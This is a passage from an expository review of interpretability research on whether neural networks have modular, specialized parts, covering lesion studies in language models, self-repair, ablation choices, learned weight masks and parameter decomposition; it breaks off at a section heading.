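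The separation doesn't seem to require training on labeled categories. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* studied a network trained only to distinguish views of one image from views of other images. Zeroing its face-selective units impaired recognition differently from zeroing its scene-selective units.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a procedure that neuroscientists use to find language regions in the brain. They gave each language model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonsense words, and selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences. In ten models, they then removed the selected units, between 0.125 and 1 percent of the total, and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. As a control, they removed three random sets of the same size from the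 remaining units.

Averaged over the ten models and three sets of tasks, the scores were:

| Units removed | Language-selective | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

In Gemma-2B, removing 46 language-selective units lowered the average score from 69.7 to 45.4. Llama-3.1-8B was much less sensitive, and removing 163 units lowered its score by less than two points.

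These units were important, but the experiment didn't establish that they were specific to language. After losing 1 percent of its units, one model continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of the word "fool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state can't understand the instructions for any task, so the experiment doesn't test whether the units also support other abilities.

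The choice of units may have made the damage more severe. Each unit was one coordinate of the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Removing a coordinate after one layer also removes what all the earlier layers had added to it. The random control only partly accounts for this, because the researchers did not match the random units to the selected ones by their usual activity level.

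The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning and social understanding. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic. To find social units, they compared stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps. Removing 1 percent of units had these effects on a multiple-choice mathematics test:

- In Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy fell from 40.3 to 32.1 percent without the reasoning units, but rose slightly to 41.6 percent without random units.
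- In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 48.8 percent to 39.8 percent without the reasoning units and to 39.4 percent without random units.

Without the random control, the result for Qwen2.5-3B would have looked like good evidence of a reasoning system.

Removing units can also bias a model toward one answer. On questions about characters with false beliefs, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy fell from 50.7 to 17.8 percent, whether the researchers removed social units or random ones. On questions about true beliefs, accuracy rose from 86 percent to at least 97 percent. The model probably came to favor the answer that is correct for true beliefs, so its low score on false beliefs doesn't necessarily mean that it lost a social ability.

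The size of the lesion also matters, because large lesions do so much general damage that the choice of units makes little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) located the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Removing the top 0.5 percent of units had an average effect of 5.34 percent, compared with 0.97 percent for random units. Removing the top 5 percent had an average effect of 15.17 percent, compared with 12.72 percent for random units.

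### Double dissociations in large language models

The strongest evidence for functional specialization in large language models comes from Han and colleagues, who tested lesions in both directions. They used pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to getting the problem right, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two versions by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer.

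They selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task, then ran the model on a different task while replacing those neurons' activity with their activity on the altered version of the same problem. If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, the replacement should push the model toward the wrong answer.

Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Removing neurons for language tasks reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on the three kinds of reasoning. Removing neurons for reasoning tasks reduced accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. This is a double dissociation between language and reasoning, and the same pattern held for formal and physical reasoning. For social reasoning, the effect was in the expected direction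 (7.9 points against 2.0) but not statistically significant.

Neurons for other domains are a better control than random ones because they are also influential, but for different tasks. The models' accuracy before the lesions was similar across domains, between 81 and 85 percent, so differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the results, even for the one-directional comparisons.

The apparent conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose language lesions left models unable to do anything, may come from how the two studies chose which units to remove. Comparing sentences with nonsense selects any unit that helps a model process sentences, including those it needs to read a question. Comparing "key" with "keys" selects only neurons that matter for a specific grammatical choice. A model may have separate neurons for such choices and still depend on shared units to read the text.

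The specialization was also concentrated in a small number of neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 0.05 percent of neurons did about 13 times as much damage to the target domain as to other domains. Removing 5 percent lowered that ratio to 2.6 and reduced accuracy in the other domains by almost 17 points.

### Compensation by other components

Removing a component can understate its importance if others make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed an attention layer from a language model as it recalled facts, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer and partly compensated. This surprised them because models never lose layers in normal use, so a backup would seem to waste parameters.

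Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and found such self-repair in many later layers of several models, on ordinary text as well as on special test sentences. The compensation was imperfect and varied a lot from case to case. Lesions therefore usually still reveal some of the damage, but the amount they reveal is an unreliable measure of what the component was doing.

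Self-repair makes dissociations especially hard to interpret. If removing group A harms arithmetic but spares grammar, A may still have contributed to both, with backup neurons taking over its role only in grammar. Even a double dissociation could partly reflect which tasks have backups. Removing a whole group reduces this risk because the group may include its own backups. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues linked to the word "an" did include theirs.

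In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that self-repair involves no reaction to damage. Suppose component A adds 4 to the score of the correct answer, and a later component B always subtracts a quarter of what A adds, so together they add 3. When a researcher removes A, B has nothing left to subtract, and the score falls by 3 instead of 4. B's contribution has risen from −1 to 0, which looks like compensation, but B is following the same rule as before.

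The score would also fall by 3 if a real backup did nothing until A was removed and then added 1. Removing A completely can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, but weakening A can. If A loses half its strength, the counterweight's contribution rises to −0.5, while the contribution of a backup that reacts only to A's complete removal stays at 0.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by asking four models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers moved these core neurons step by step from their normal activity to their activity for the opposite statement, and measured the contributions of 81 later components. They fitted the straight line

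E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is a component's contribution, λ is 1 for normal activity and −1 for the opposite statement, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the coupling. For 68 of the 81 components, γ was reliably different from zero. In 52 cases it was negative, which means that the component opposed the core neurons, as B opposes A in the example. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two intermediate values fairly well.

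This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair reflects connections already active in the intact model. But it covers mainly one kind of question, and the researchers chose the 81 components because they promote or suppress words related to truth, so backups that switch on only after damage may exist elsewhere. Either way, if removing one part changes what another contributes, the two parts don't work independently.

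### What replaces the missing activity

A network always needs some value for each neuron, so researchers must choose what to put in place of the activity they remove. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activity to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the neuron's activity from another input.

Zero may be far outside the neuron's normal range. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 for true statements and 5 for false ones. Later neurons may have adapted to a value of about 5.5, as they would to a fixed bias. Setting the neuron to zero on a true statement changes its activity six times as much as replacing the statement with a false one. It also pushes the activity toward "false", so the resulting damage reflects more than lost information. If the values were 5 for true and 6 for false, the same operation would push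 the network toward the correct answer.

In this example, the mean of 5.5 would favor neither answer. When mean ablation covers several neurons, it can also create a combination of activities that never occurs. Suppose exactly one of two neurons is active on every input, with an activity of 1, and each is active on half the inputs. Mean ablation would set both to 0.5. Resampling both neurons from the same input gives a realistic combination, but that combination may conflict with the rest of the network. Resampling also supplies information about the wrong input, and the size of the disturbance depends on which input the researcher draws.

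Han and colleagues used a controlled form of resampling, in which the replacement always came from the altered version of the same problem. If a neuron has the same activity in both versions, the replacement does not change it, even if the model depends on that neuron. The method could therefore miss neurons that are essential to several domains. To check their results, the researchers repeated the lesions in Qwen2.5-32B using zeros and means as replacement values. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

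| Domain of the removed neurons | Altered version | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The altered version did the most damage within each domain, as expected, because it gives the model misleading information. But all three methods harmed the neurons' own domain more than the others, so the choice of replacement affects the size of the loss but not whether the dissociation appears. With zeros or means, the model lost less than nine points even in the worst case, so it kept much of its ability in each domain without these neurons.

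### Dependence and dedicated jobs

Removing a group of neurons can stop a network from doing a task even if the group doesn't do the task itself, just as removing a radio's fuse stops the music. A double dissociation makes this explanation less likely, because removing something every task needs would affect every task. However, the group might still supply something only one task needs. For example, neurons that detect digits would be essential for written arithmetic even if they did no addition.

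Measuring the effect of a removal on different words separately can narrow down what a group of neurons does. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) studied two small sets of units in an older recurrent language model, nine "controllers" and ten "integrators". Averaged over all words, removing the controllers harmed predictions more than removing random units, while removing the integrators harmed them less. At the last word of a sentence, the pattern reversed. The average alone would not have revealed the integrators' role.

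Researchers can also test whether a part is sufficient for a behavior by keeping it and removing the rest. Shilov and colleagues did this within selected layers. A part that passes this kind of test may still need the other layers to prepare its inputs and use its outputs.

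## Finding the weights a task needs with learned masks

Removing a neuron can harm every task that uses it, even if each task depends on different weights into it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (*Are Neural Nets Modular?*, 2020) therefore looked for modules among individual weights. They regard weights as the parts that compute and neurons as little more than wires. To find the weights a task needs, they learn a weight mask, which selects the weights to keep so that the network can still do that task.

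### Training a mask

The method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole problem, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an adjustable number l. The probability of keeping the weight is σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), and it starts at 0.9.
3. Make a random keep-or-drop decision for every weight, run the masked network on examples of the chosen task, and adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the task's loss plus a penalty, α × (l₁ + l₂ + …). Repeat this many times.
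4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half and set the rest to zero.

The penalty lowers every weight's probability of being kept, so a weight remains only if removing it would hurt performance on the task. Each weight is either kept or removed entirely, because fractional masks could rescale the weights and so create a new function.

Gradient descent needs a smooth quantity to adjust, and a keep-or-drop decision isn't smooth. Csordás and colleagues use a formula called the Gumbel-sigmoid. It takes two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

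s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)).

The weight stays if s is above 0.5, which happens exactly when U₁ > U₂^(e^l). For a given U₂ the probability of this is 1 − U₂^(e^l), and averaging over U₂ gives σ(l), as intended. The network computes its output with the resulting 0 or 1, but the gradient calculation uses the smooth number s instead, an approximation known as a straight-through gradient. Its error doesn't build up from layer to layer, because each path through the calculation contains at most one such substitution.

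If the strength of the penalty, α, is too low, masks keep weights that their tasks don't need, and the tasks seem to share more weights than they do. Setting it too high makes masks lose essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole problem, raising α until performance began to fall, and then lowering it slightly.

Two scores measure how much the masks for two tasks overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the number in both divided by the size of the smaller mask. If one task needs 100 weights and another needs those 100 plus 280 more, the IoU is 0.26, but the IoMin is 1. In a small image classifier, pairs of masks trained separately for the same task had an average IoU of 0.93, so the procedure is fairly repeatable.

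Nobody knows how much overlap to expect from a modular network, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on performance. They test each mask on the task it was trained for and on the other task. They also lesion weights, instead of neurons, by inverting each mask. The inverted mask removes the weights that the mask's original task needs and keeps all the others.

### Addition, multiplication and two additions

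Csordás and colleagues look for two properties in a network. Specialization means that it uses different weights for different functions, and reuse means that it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. An engineer would want both in a calculator, since separate circuits for adding and multiplying keep it well organized, and using the same adding circuit for every pair of keys avoids waste.

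To test specialization, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers below 100, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which one to perform. One network was fully connected, and the other was an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it remembers. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones.

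With only the weights for addition, the fully connected network added the numbers even when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM usually output neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

To test whether networks reuse weights, the researchers trained them to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each sum. The fully connected network received one pair at a time, because it could not use the same weights for both sums at once. The LSTM received both pairs for several time steps, so it could have computed one sum after the other.

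The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of network after the removal of one task's weights. Guessing would give about 1 percent.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on | Fully connected | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition's | Addition / multiplication | 13 / 69 | 2 / 6 |
| Multiplication's | Addition / multiplication | 20 / 17 | 1 / 2 |
| First sum's | First sum / second sum | 20 / 94 | 2 / 100 |
| Second sum's | First sum / second sum | 92 / 21 | 99 / 2 |

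The two sums show a clear double dissociation, but the two different operations don't. An LSTM without the weights for the first sum still got the second sum right every time, so it had learned the same operation twice. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks depend on different parts of the network, but those parts may do the same job on different inputs.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that typical networks specialize their weights but don't reuse them. The evidence for specialization is weaker than the evidence against reuse, because removing the weights used for multiplication ruined addition in both networks, and they call the separation limited. They infer that overlap depends more on whether tasks share inputs and outputs than on whether they are similar.

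To test whether the method could detect reuse, the researchers copied the first sum's input and output weights over those of the second, so that the hidden layers received identical signals for both sums. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers.

A learned mask identifies only one set of weights that is enough for a task, and the network may have others. In another check, the researchers inverted a mask only in the hidden layers of the double-addition networks and left the input and output layers intact. Accuracy was then around 90 percent on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The networks seem to have contained several subnetworks that could each do the task.

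In a third experiment, the researchers trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled. They let it relearn its first layer for each task, so it could have unscrambled the pixels there and reused the other layers. But the tasks shared less than 20 percent of the weights as long as unused weights remained. Sharing rose substantially in the later layers when the researchers initialized the masks to strongly favor weights from earlier tasks.

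Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because routing is hard to learn, though they didn't test this explanation separately. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring c and d to the place where a and b normally arrive, in the same format, and then send the result to a different output. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving information, so the weights that move it also transform it. Learning a second adder may be easier.

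### Rules, equations and image classes

The same question arises in tasks with more complicated rules. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into moves such as JUMP JUMP. Networks trained with "jump" only by itself usually fail on commands like "jump twice", even if their training included "walk twice". They may have learned the general rule but not that "jump" is a word like "walk", or they may never have learned the rule.

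To separate these possibilities, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, so that the networks could handle "jump" in combinations. They then trained masks on a subset of the data where "jump" appeared only alone. If the networks used one general rule, the weights for "walk twice" and for plain "jump" should have been enough for "jump twice". But accuracy on the combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the JUMP move.

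Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers trained on five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, including sorting numbers and solving linear equations. Masks trained on easy problems consistently did worse on hard ones, even though both follow the same rules. They conclude that the networks had learned weights for particular combinations instead of general rules.

This inference is weaker than the one from double addition. The penalty favors the smallest set of weights that handles the examples used. If a network had both a general rule and a shortcut for plain "jump" that uses few weights, the mask could keep the shortcut and remove the weights that connect "jump" to the rule. The experiment shows that the weights kept for the simple cases were not enough for the complex ones, but it does not show that the full network lacked a general rule.

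For image classifiers, the researchers trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes left out. They kept the output layer's connections for that class, so any drop in accuracy had to come from earlier layers. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the omitted class fell by 40 to 60 percent, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. In a 110-layer network, the drop for some omitted classes was close to 100 percent. Without the weights for airplanes, the small network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, perhaps because all three often have a blue background.

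Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found that clusters of neurons in image classifiers were mostly no more specific to particular classes than random groups. Both results can be true, since the weights that serve one class may be spread over many neurons. But the masks probably exaggerate the separation. When the training images include no airplanes, "airplane" is always a wrong answer, so removing a weight that favors it improves the results, even if that weight also helps a little with other classes.

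### Subnetworks for parts of a task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for the weights behind particular steps of a task, which they call subroutines. Csordás and colleagues hadn't done this in their SCAN experiments, where one such step is repeating a move. In one task from *Break It Down*, a network saw four images of two shapes each and had to find the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it. The network could solve this by checking "inside" and "touching" separately, or by matching each image to a stored template of the combination.

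The researchers trained a mask for each subroutine with a deterministic method. They multiplied each weight by σ(βs), where s is trainable, and raised β during training until every mask value was nearly 0 or 1. If the network has a separate part for "inside", the masked network should do well when the odd image violates "inside" and badly when it violates "touching". If that part is removed, the rest of the network should do the reverse.

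Lepori and colleagues ran these tests on 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine. They used two convolutional networks, with tasks that combined "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes, and a small language model, with tasks about grammatical agreement. The masked networks did significantly better on their own subroutine in all 16 combinations, but the removal test gave a significant difference in only eight. They say that many models implement subroutines in modular subnetworks but that most don't divide the task perfectly. That is a fair reading of the results if "many" means about half.

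In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the task that combined number and touching, removing the part for "touching" selectively harmed that subroutine, but removing the part for number had no clear selective effect. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network handled "touching" in a small, modular subnetwork and number more diffusely. The mask sizes don't fit this description well. Across the three trained copies of the network, the masks for "touching" kept between 4 and 42 percent of the weights available to them, and those for number kept between 1 and 9 percent. Perhaps the masks for number isolated only one of several routes to the answer, as in the double-addition networks, so removing it left the others in place.

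These results are consistent with the lack of reuse. "Inside" and "touching" are different functions, so having separate weights for them is specialization. Testing reuse would require a task that needs the same subroutine in two places.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, came closer to such a test. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask over neuron outputs rather than weights, and replaced each output outside the mask with its average. The result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for one behavior.

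Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. For comparison, two random sets the size of the largest circuit, which contained 39 percent of the neurons, would have an IoU of about 0.24. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and about 60 percent of the smaller circuit inside the larger one.

The better evidence for reuse comes from running one operation's circuit on another operation. The circuits for swapping and for repeating a string could also copy, but the copying circuit could do neither. The copying circuit was the smallest of the ten, and most of it was contained in the others. This suggests that several operations share a copying part. The overlap also fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that tasks tend to share weights when they share inputs and outputs, since all ten operations read and write strings in the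 same way.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either one. The circuits for repeating and reversing a string each failed at "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but together they reached 78 percent accuracy. However, the full model was already over 95 percent accurate at this task, and a union of two circuits contains more of the full model than either does. Adding the same number of random neurons to one circuit instead would show how much of the gain comes from size alone. Some combinations also reduced accuracy. The circuit for reversing was up to 96 percent accurate at its own task, but only 45 percent when combined with the circuit for swapping.

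### Masks that work on untrained networks

All these studies face the objection that a mask can create an ability instead of finding one. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took networks with random weights and chose which weights to keep based on how they would have changed in training. The weights themselves were never trained, yet the masked networks recognized handwritten digits with up to 86 percent accuracy when the remaining weights in each layer differed only in sign. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a kind of training.

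Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, learned masks directly. Inside a large random network, they found a subnetwork that classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as ResNet-34, a standard trained network, with fewer weights. They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If a randomly weighted subnetwork has probability q of being good enough, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. Even 100 weights allow about 10³⁰ different masks, so good subnetworks will exist even if q is extremely small.

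Good performance from a masked network is therefore no evidence that the trained network uses those weights for the task. Csordás and colleagues reply that their masks were unlikely to create anything new, because each target task was part of what the network had already learned. They also masked about half of a network's layers and left the others complete. If the mask had changed how the network computes, the masked and unmasked layers should have stopped working together, but accuracy fell only a little in nearly all cases. The exception was a large double-addition network, and a smaller version of it passed the test. They also argue that masks on random networks work best on easy tasks like digit recognition, but the ImageNet result weakens this argument.

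The most direct control is to repeat the whole analysis on a random network, as Lepori and colleagues did. Masks on random networks also produced subnetworks that handled one subroutine and not the other, so this half of their evidence, which had succeeded in all 16 cases, was not specific to trained networks. The removal test did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Removing the subnetwork from a random ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to chance on everything, and in the random language model the effect was often the opposite of what a modular network would show. The trained ResNet-50's results differed significantly from those of random networks except for number in the number-and-touching task and both subroutines in the inside-and-touching task.

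Even this control was lenient, because the researchers tuned the mask training only on the trained networks. For each trained network, they tried up to 24 settings and chose the one with the largest selective effect of removal. They then used the same settings for the random networks. A search for high values tends to find them by chance, as with Q, so they should have run the same search on the random networks.

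### From single weights to weight components

Masks on single weights have the same weakness as lesions of single neurons, because one weight can serve two functions. For example, a layer might receive a + b and a − b, as in the earlier example of mixed neurons, and have to triple a and leave b unchanged, so that its outputs are 3a + b and 3a − b. Its weights are then 2 and 1 for the first output, and 1 and 2 for the second. Even if b is always zero, the layer needs all four weights to triple a. If a is always zero, it needs all four to preserve b. The two masks are therefore identical, which suggests that the layer does not process a and b separately, even though it scales them independently.

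But the table of weights is the sum of two simpler tables:

| | Weights for first output | Weights for second output |
|---|---|---|
| Component for a | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Component for b | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Sum | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

Removing the first component deletes a and leaves b intact, and removing the second does the reverse. Parameter decomposition searches for such components automatically. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version in which the components add up to the original weights, as few as possible are active on any input, and each is as simple as possible. Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method was practical only for very small models.

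*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute this requires by building each weight matrix from rank-one components. Like the two in the example, each component responds to a single direction in the layer's input and produces output along a single direction. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

Small additional networks estimate how important each component is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by

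m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays, and one with g = 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. Training adjusts the components and the estimates together so that the masked network gives the same output as the original, while a penalty keeps the values of g low.

The random strengths make this a stricter test than an ordinary mask. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. An ordinary mask would drop both, since removing them together changes nothing. But removing only one changes the output by 5, so this method counts both as important. The important components must also work when all the others are present, which rules out subnetworks that succeed only because the mask has turned off the rest. Because the method estimates importance for each input, researchers don't need to list tasks in advance.

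Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew, and it recovered the known parts in all of them. They left open how to scale the method to real models and how to group the rank-one pieces into larger parts that span several layers.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a revised version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version uses both random strengths and strengths chosen by a search to do as much damage as possible. The decomposition of the model's 24 attention and fully connected matrices used about 10,000 components. On average, 205 of them (2.1 percent) mattered at any one position in a text. Many had a recognizable role. In the attention layers, components typically spanned several heads, so a search for modules among whole heads would have missed them. As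 a demonstration, the researchers also edited components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

The reconstruction is incomplete. The model predicted text almost as well as the original when all components were at full strength. When the researchers gave the unimportant components random strengths, it did only as well as the original had after 27 percent of its training. Keeping only the components above an importance threshold lowered this to between 8 and 12 percent, depending on the threshold.

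Deliberate attacks did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination and 25 after 160 steps. Small effects can add up to a failure like this. If 10,000 components each moved a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down, removing a random half would typically shift the score by about 0.5. Removing only those that push it up would lower it by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, but these components are not independent in the strict sense that the method aims for.

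The 2.1 percent figure also needs careful interpretation as evidence of modularity, because Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and the training penalizes components for being important. The result shows that a decomposition with few active parts exists and reproduces much of the model's behavior. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would help show how much of this sparsity comes from what the model learned.

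Components that are active on few inputs also need not form larger modules, since each could combine with a different set of components every time. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster components that are important on the same inputs, but they seldom used it because single components were usually interpretable already. Their results therefore describe the small pieces of one language model in detail but do not show whether those pieces combine into a few large parts with separate functions.

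## Whether weakly connected parts do separate jobs

Researchers can test whether structure produces function by building a division into a network and measuring what each part learns. Béna and Goodman did this with two recurrent subnetworks of 100 neurons each. Each subnetwork is fully connected internally, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the two exists. Because they set p before training, they knew exactly how modular the structure was.

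### A task that needs one bit of communication

Each subnetwork receives an image of one handwritten digit. Together they must output one of the two digits, and the correct choice depends on whether the digits have the same parity (both even or both odd). For 0 and 3, which have different parity, the answer is 3. Each subnetwork could recognize its own digit and send the other subnetwork one bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes about 3.3 bits, so most of the information about a digit would stay in the subnetwork that receives it.

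The score Q follows directly from p. If each subnetwork has n neurons, there are n² connections inside each one and pn² in each direction between them, or 2n² + 2pn² in total. A share of 1/(1 + p) is therefore inside the subnetworks. Each subnetwork has half of all the connection ends, so the null model predicts a share of 1/2. The difference is

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p).

Q is 0 when all the cross-connections exist and 0.5 when none do. The table also gives the number of cross-connections in each direction, for subnetworks of 100 neurons and for the smaller subnetworks in a later version of the study.

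| Share p | Q | Cross-connections, 100 neurons | Cross-connections, 25 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 100 | 6 |
| 0.11 | 0.40 | 1,100 | 69 |
| 0.18 | 0.35 | 1,800 | 113 |
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 625 |

### Specialization near complete separation

In the 2021 version of the study, Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- Retrained bottleneck: each subnetwork's activity passes through a narrow layer on its way to the output. After training, the researchers froze the subnetwork and retrained only the readout from this layer to name one of the digits. A specialized subnetwork supports high accuracy on its own digit and low accuracy on the other.
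- Weight mask: they learned a mask for recognizing one digit and checked which subnetwork contained the weights it kept.
- Correlation: they compared a subnetwork's activity on pairs of examples that shared one digit and differed in the other. If the activity stays similar whenever the first digit is the same, the subnetwork mainly represents that digit.

By all three measures, the subnetworks specialized clearly only when very few connections joined them. They could show almost no specialization even at a Q of 0.35, which is 70 percent of the maximum.

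Béna and Goodman's 2025 journal version uses subnetworks of 25 neurons, enough to solve the task without much spare capacity. It replaces the mask with a lesion. A new readout learns to name the digits from both subnetworks, and the researchers then switch one subnetwork off to see which digit the readout names less accurately. The journal version also turns the bottleneck measure into a general probe, a separate small network that learns to name a digit from one subnetwork's activity.

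They converted each measure to a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a probe identifies a subnetwork's own digit with 95 percent accuracy and the other digit with 50 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy, so the rescaled accuracies are (0.95 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.94 and (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44. The subnetwork's score is the difference, 0.5. If the other subnetwork has the same accuracies for its own digit and the other digit, the whole network also scores 0.5.

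Specialization was still weak at Q values above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum Q. Test accuracy increased with the number of cross-connections, so the most specialized networks were also the least accurate.

Part of the explanation may be that Q changes little in the range that matters. Removing the last 1 percent of cross-connections changes Q by only 0.01, but it ends all communication between the parts. Q also depends on the share of connections that run between the parts, not on their number. Depending on its size, a network with a Q of 0.49 can have 6 cross-connections in each direction or 100, and 100 can carry far more than the single bit the task requires.

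A probe detects any information about the other digit, including information the network never uses. Even cross-connections with random weights would carry some of this information, and the loss doesn't reward the network for removing it. The lesion test uses a new readout, so it doesn't measure what the original network depends on. Low scores therefore show that both subnetworks contain information about both digits, but not that both subnetworks help recognize both digits.

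### Inputs, capacity and timing

In the journal version, Béna and Goodman also varied the task and the architecture to find out when subnetworks specialize. Specialization declined when they made the two digits more likely to be equal, since knowing one digit then reveals a lot about the other. It increased when the subnetworks saw letters from two separate sets instead.

Access to the inputs mattered even more. When each subnetwork received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of cross-connections, and fewer connections led to more specialization. When both subnetworks received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mainly on their size. They began to specialize when they became too small for either one to recognize both digits.

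Specialization scores also depended on how the network produced its output. In one design, each subnetwork had its own readout, and the network used the stronger answer. Often one subnetwork mainly determined the output, which required information about both digits, while the other supplied context. This arrangement received low specialization scores, although Béna and Goodman acknowledge that determining the output and supplying context could be seen as separate jobs. Networks with a shared readout scored higher.

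Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single example. It dropped as soon as densely connected subnetworks began to communicate. With fixed images it then stayed level, but with noisy images it kept falling, because each time step brought new information to exchange. In another experiment, where the digits appeared at random times, a subnetwork whose own digit hadn't yet appeared began to represent the other one, especially if there were many cross-connections. A single specialization score for a trained network may not show such changes.

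### Training networks to have a low n-cut

Béna and Goodman imposed the division by leaving out connections. Other researchers start with a standard network and encourage it to become modular during training. Filan and colleagues penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian. They did this because, by the Cheeger inequality, a graph with a low second eigenvalue has a good division into two parts. A related theorem links the k-th eigenvalue to divisions into k parts. As long as no two eigenvalues are equal, each one changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can lower it. Roughly, the penalty acts most strongly on edges whose ends have very different values in the eigenvector, which are the edges between the emerging groups.

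Calculating eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using digit images of 7 × 7 pixels. Ten networks trained with the penalty were easier to divide than ten trained without it, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies, and they lost little accuracy.

Their other method needs less computation and changes only the initial weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of c tags, multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and multiplies the weights between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1). With four tags and β = 0.5, these factors are 0.5 and 2.5. About a quarter of the connections join neurons with the same tag, so the average connection strength stays about the same (0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1). The training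 procedure is unchanged.

Filan and colleagues claim success for these methods only in fully connected networks, not convolutional ones. The n-cut also can't show whether the clusters do different jobs.

### Enmeshment and the missing control

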